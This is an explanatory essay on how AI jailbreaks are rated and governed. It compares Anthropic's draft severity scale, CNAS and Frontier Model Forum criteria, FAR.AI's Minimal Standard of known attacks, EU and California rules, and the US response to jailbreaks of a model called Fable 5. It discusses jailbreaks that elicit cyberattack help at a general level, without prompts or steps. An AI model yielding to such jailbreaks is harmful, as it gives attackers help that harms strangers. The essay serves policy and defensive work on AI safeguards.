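Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets an AI model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have scored highly before then, but it would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so many jailbreaks of closed models should lose much of their score within a year.

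This is reasonable if the question is how much harm one jailbreak adds. But it lets a careless developer lower the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks. If one company releases a model that helps attackers freely, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model adds little harm. Every developer could then report low severity while attackers got more and more help overall.

The scale also leaves out how often people will use a jailbreak, although discoverability gives a hint. Software security had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and was a model for Anthropic's draft. The Resilient Cyber newsletter cites research that found that picking flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than picking them at random. A later system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30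 days, and companies now combine it with CVSS. The newsletter also points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

CNAS proposes four slightly different criteria. Three of them, "universality", "unlocks" and "diffusion", roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth would have reflected the progress the AI Security Institute's team made on Fable 5 in two days, which Anthropic's criteria would reflect only indirectly.

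In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. It resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These are close to the first three of Anthropic's criteria. The forum's director, Meserole (2026), calls it an industry-supported non-profit, and its members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The industry may therefore be settling on one approach, at least for cyber misuse.

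### A floor of known attacks

A severity scale grades a jailbreak after someone has found it, while FAR.AI's Minimal Standard tests a whole model against attacks that are already known. To meet the standard, a developer needs safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of these attacks from reliably getting usable help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues call this a minimum because they think it is too hard for now to decide how strong safeguards ought to be, which takes detailed modelling of attackers and risks. It is much easier to decide that a developer should stop readily available attacks using defences that several competitors already run. The assumed attacker can collect and combine methods from public sources but doesn't adapt an attack to the model's replies.

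The result is informative mainly when a model fails, because that shows a low-effort attacker can break the model and the developer could have prevented it with methods others have published. A pass doesn't show whether the model can withstand adaptive attackers, so the standard couldn't have settled the June dispute about what experts could do.

Other companies' behaviour also affects the Minimal Standard and the severity scale differently. A careless competitor lowers severity scores for everyone, but the minimum rises when leading developers adopt new defences, because the rest can copy them. FAR.AI plans to add attacks as methods improve. The minimum could still become too low if all the leading developers neglected the same weakness, since it is based on current practice and not on how much harm is tolerable.

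Governments could start using a test like this almost immediately. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests requiring it for public contracts and using the results to decide which models to test more closely. The test would be a poor basis for approving the most capable models, because states and skilled criminals would not limit themselves to the attacks it includes.

### What the rules require

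The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring a named attacker. Developers who follow it specify which attackers their security measures against theft should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Their safeguards against misuse should withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, and testers should match the abilities of realistic misusers. The developer chooses the hours, the budget and the number of attackers. Developers generally have to involve independent evaluators and are supervised by the European Commission's AI Office.

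California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law doesn't require them to name a class of attacker. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, but a developer that openly assumed a weak attacker and defended against it would probably comply.

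A developer can therefore satisfy much of both sets of rules without showing that its assumptions are adequate. METR (2025) published a template framework drawn mainly from the European code and partly from SB 53, but doesn't believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies had published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

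The American arrangements of June 2026 give the government more opportunity to test models but give outsiders less information about what the tests assume. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require a licence, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Fable 5, and Lawfare concludes that the result works like a licensing system in practice.

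To help resolve the dispute, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its models and safeguards and to tell them about significant jailbreaks. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic reports that they found both versions extraordinarily strong. But nobody has published a description of the attacker that government testers are supposed to imitate, while the nuclear regulator publishes at least a general description of its design basis threat. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

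### Who should choose the attacker

Developers know their own systems best. They see the traffic, know how the safeguards work and can change a classifier in days. They can also weigh the benefits to legitimate users, which matters in cybersecurity because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly lets its members set their own thresholds for cyber risk and judge which safeguards are sufficient.

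When a developer's classifier blocks a harmless request, the developer may lose a customer, but when it misses an attack, the harm usually falls on strangers. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore assume too weak an attacker and leave too narrow a safety margin. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers also have a reason to understate the severity of a jailbreak, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which often tests models for developers, and reports that these developers dispute its severity ratings and set repair deadlines on their own.

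Regulators have the opposite problem. The public will blame them for an attack they failed to prevent, but few people will notice the work an overcautious classifier blocked. Regulators also have advantages companies can't match, such as intelligence about hostile states and the authority to decide which risks the public should bear. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US government agencies use that authority to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

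The Fable 5 case is evidence for giving regulators a set procedure. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models, rate their severity and match the response to the rating. Trying Amazon's method on other models would have tested Anthropic's main claim before the government acted. Anthropic did that testing itself over the following two weeks, while its customers had no access.

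A common standards body could make the ratings consistent. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that it will be hard to get people to trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, a project the newsletter's author helped to found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, alert every affected developer and publish how long fixes take. They would base it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws between companies since 1988.

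But such bodies depend on developers to cooperate, and they may act more slowly than the models develop. Many of their experts also come from the industry. OWASP's project has founding members from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as from American government agencies. The nuclear regulator's experience after 2001 suggests that industry influence can weaken a standard even when a public body makes the final decision.

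A standards body can make two scores comparable, but it has no mandate to decide how much harm the public should accept. An elected government has that mandate, and it could describe publicly the attacker it wants developers to stop, in general terms if necessary, and say how often it would tolerate that attacker succeeding. Developers would then choose the safeguards, and independent testers would check them against that attacker. In June the Commerce Department instead made a decision about access to one company's models, and the public still doesn't know how strong an attacker the department expected Fable 5 to withstand.
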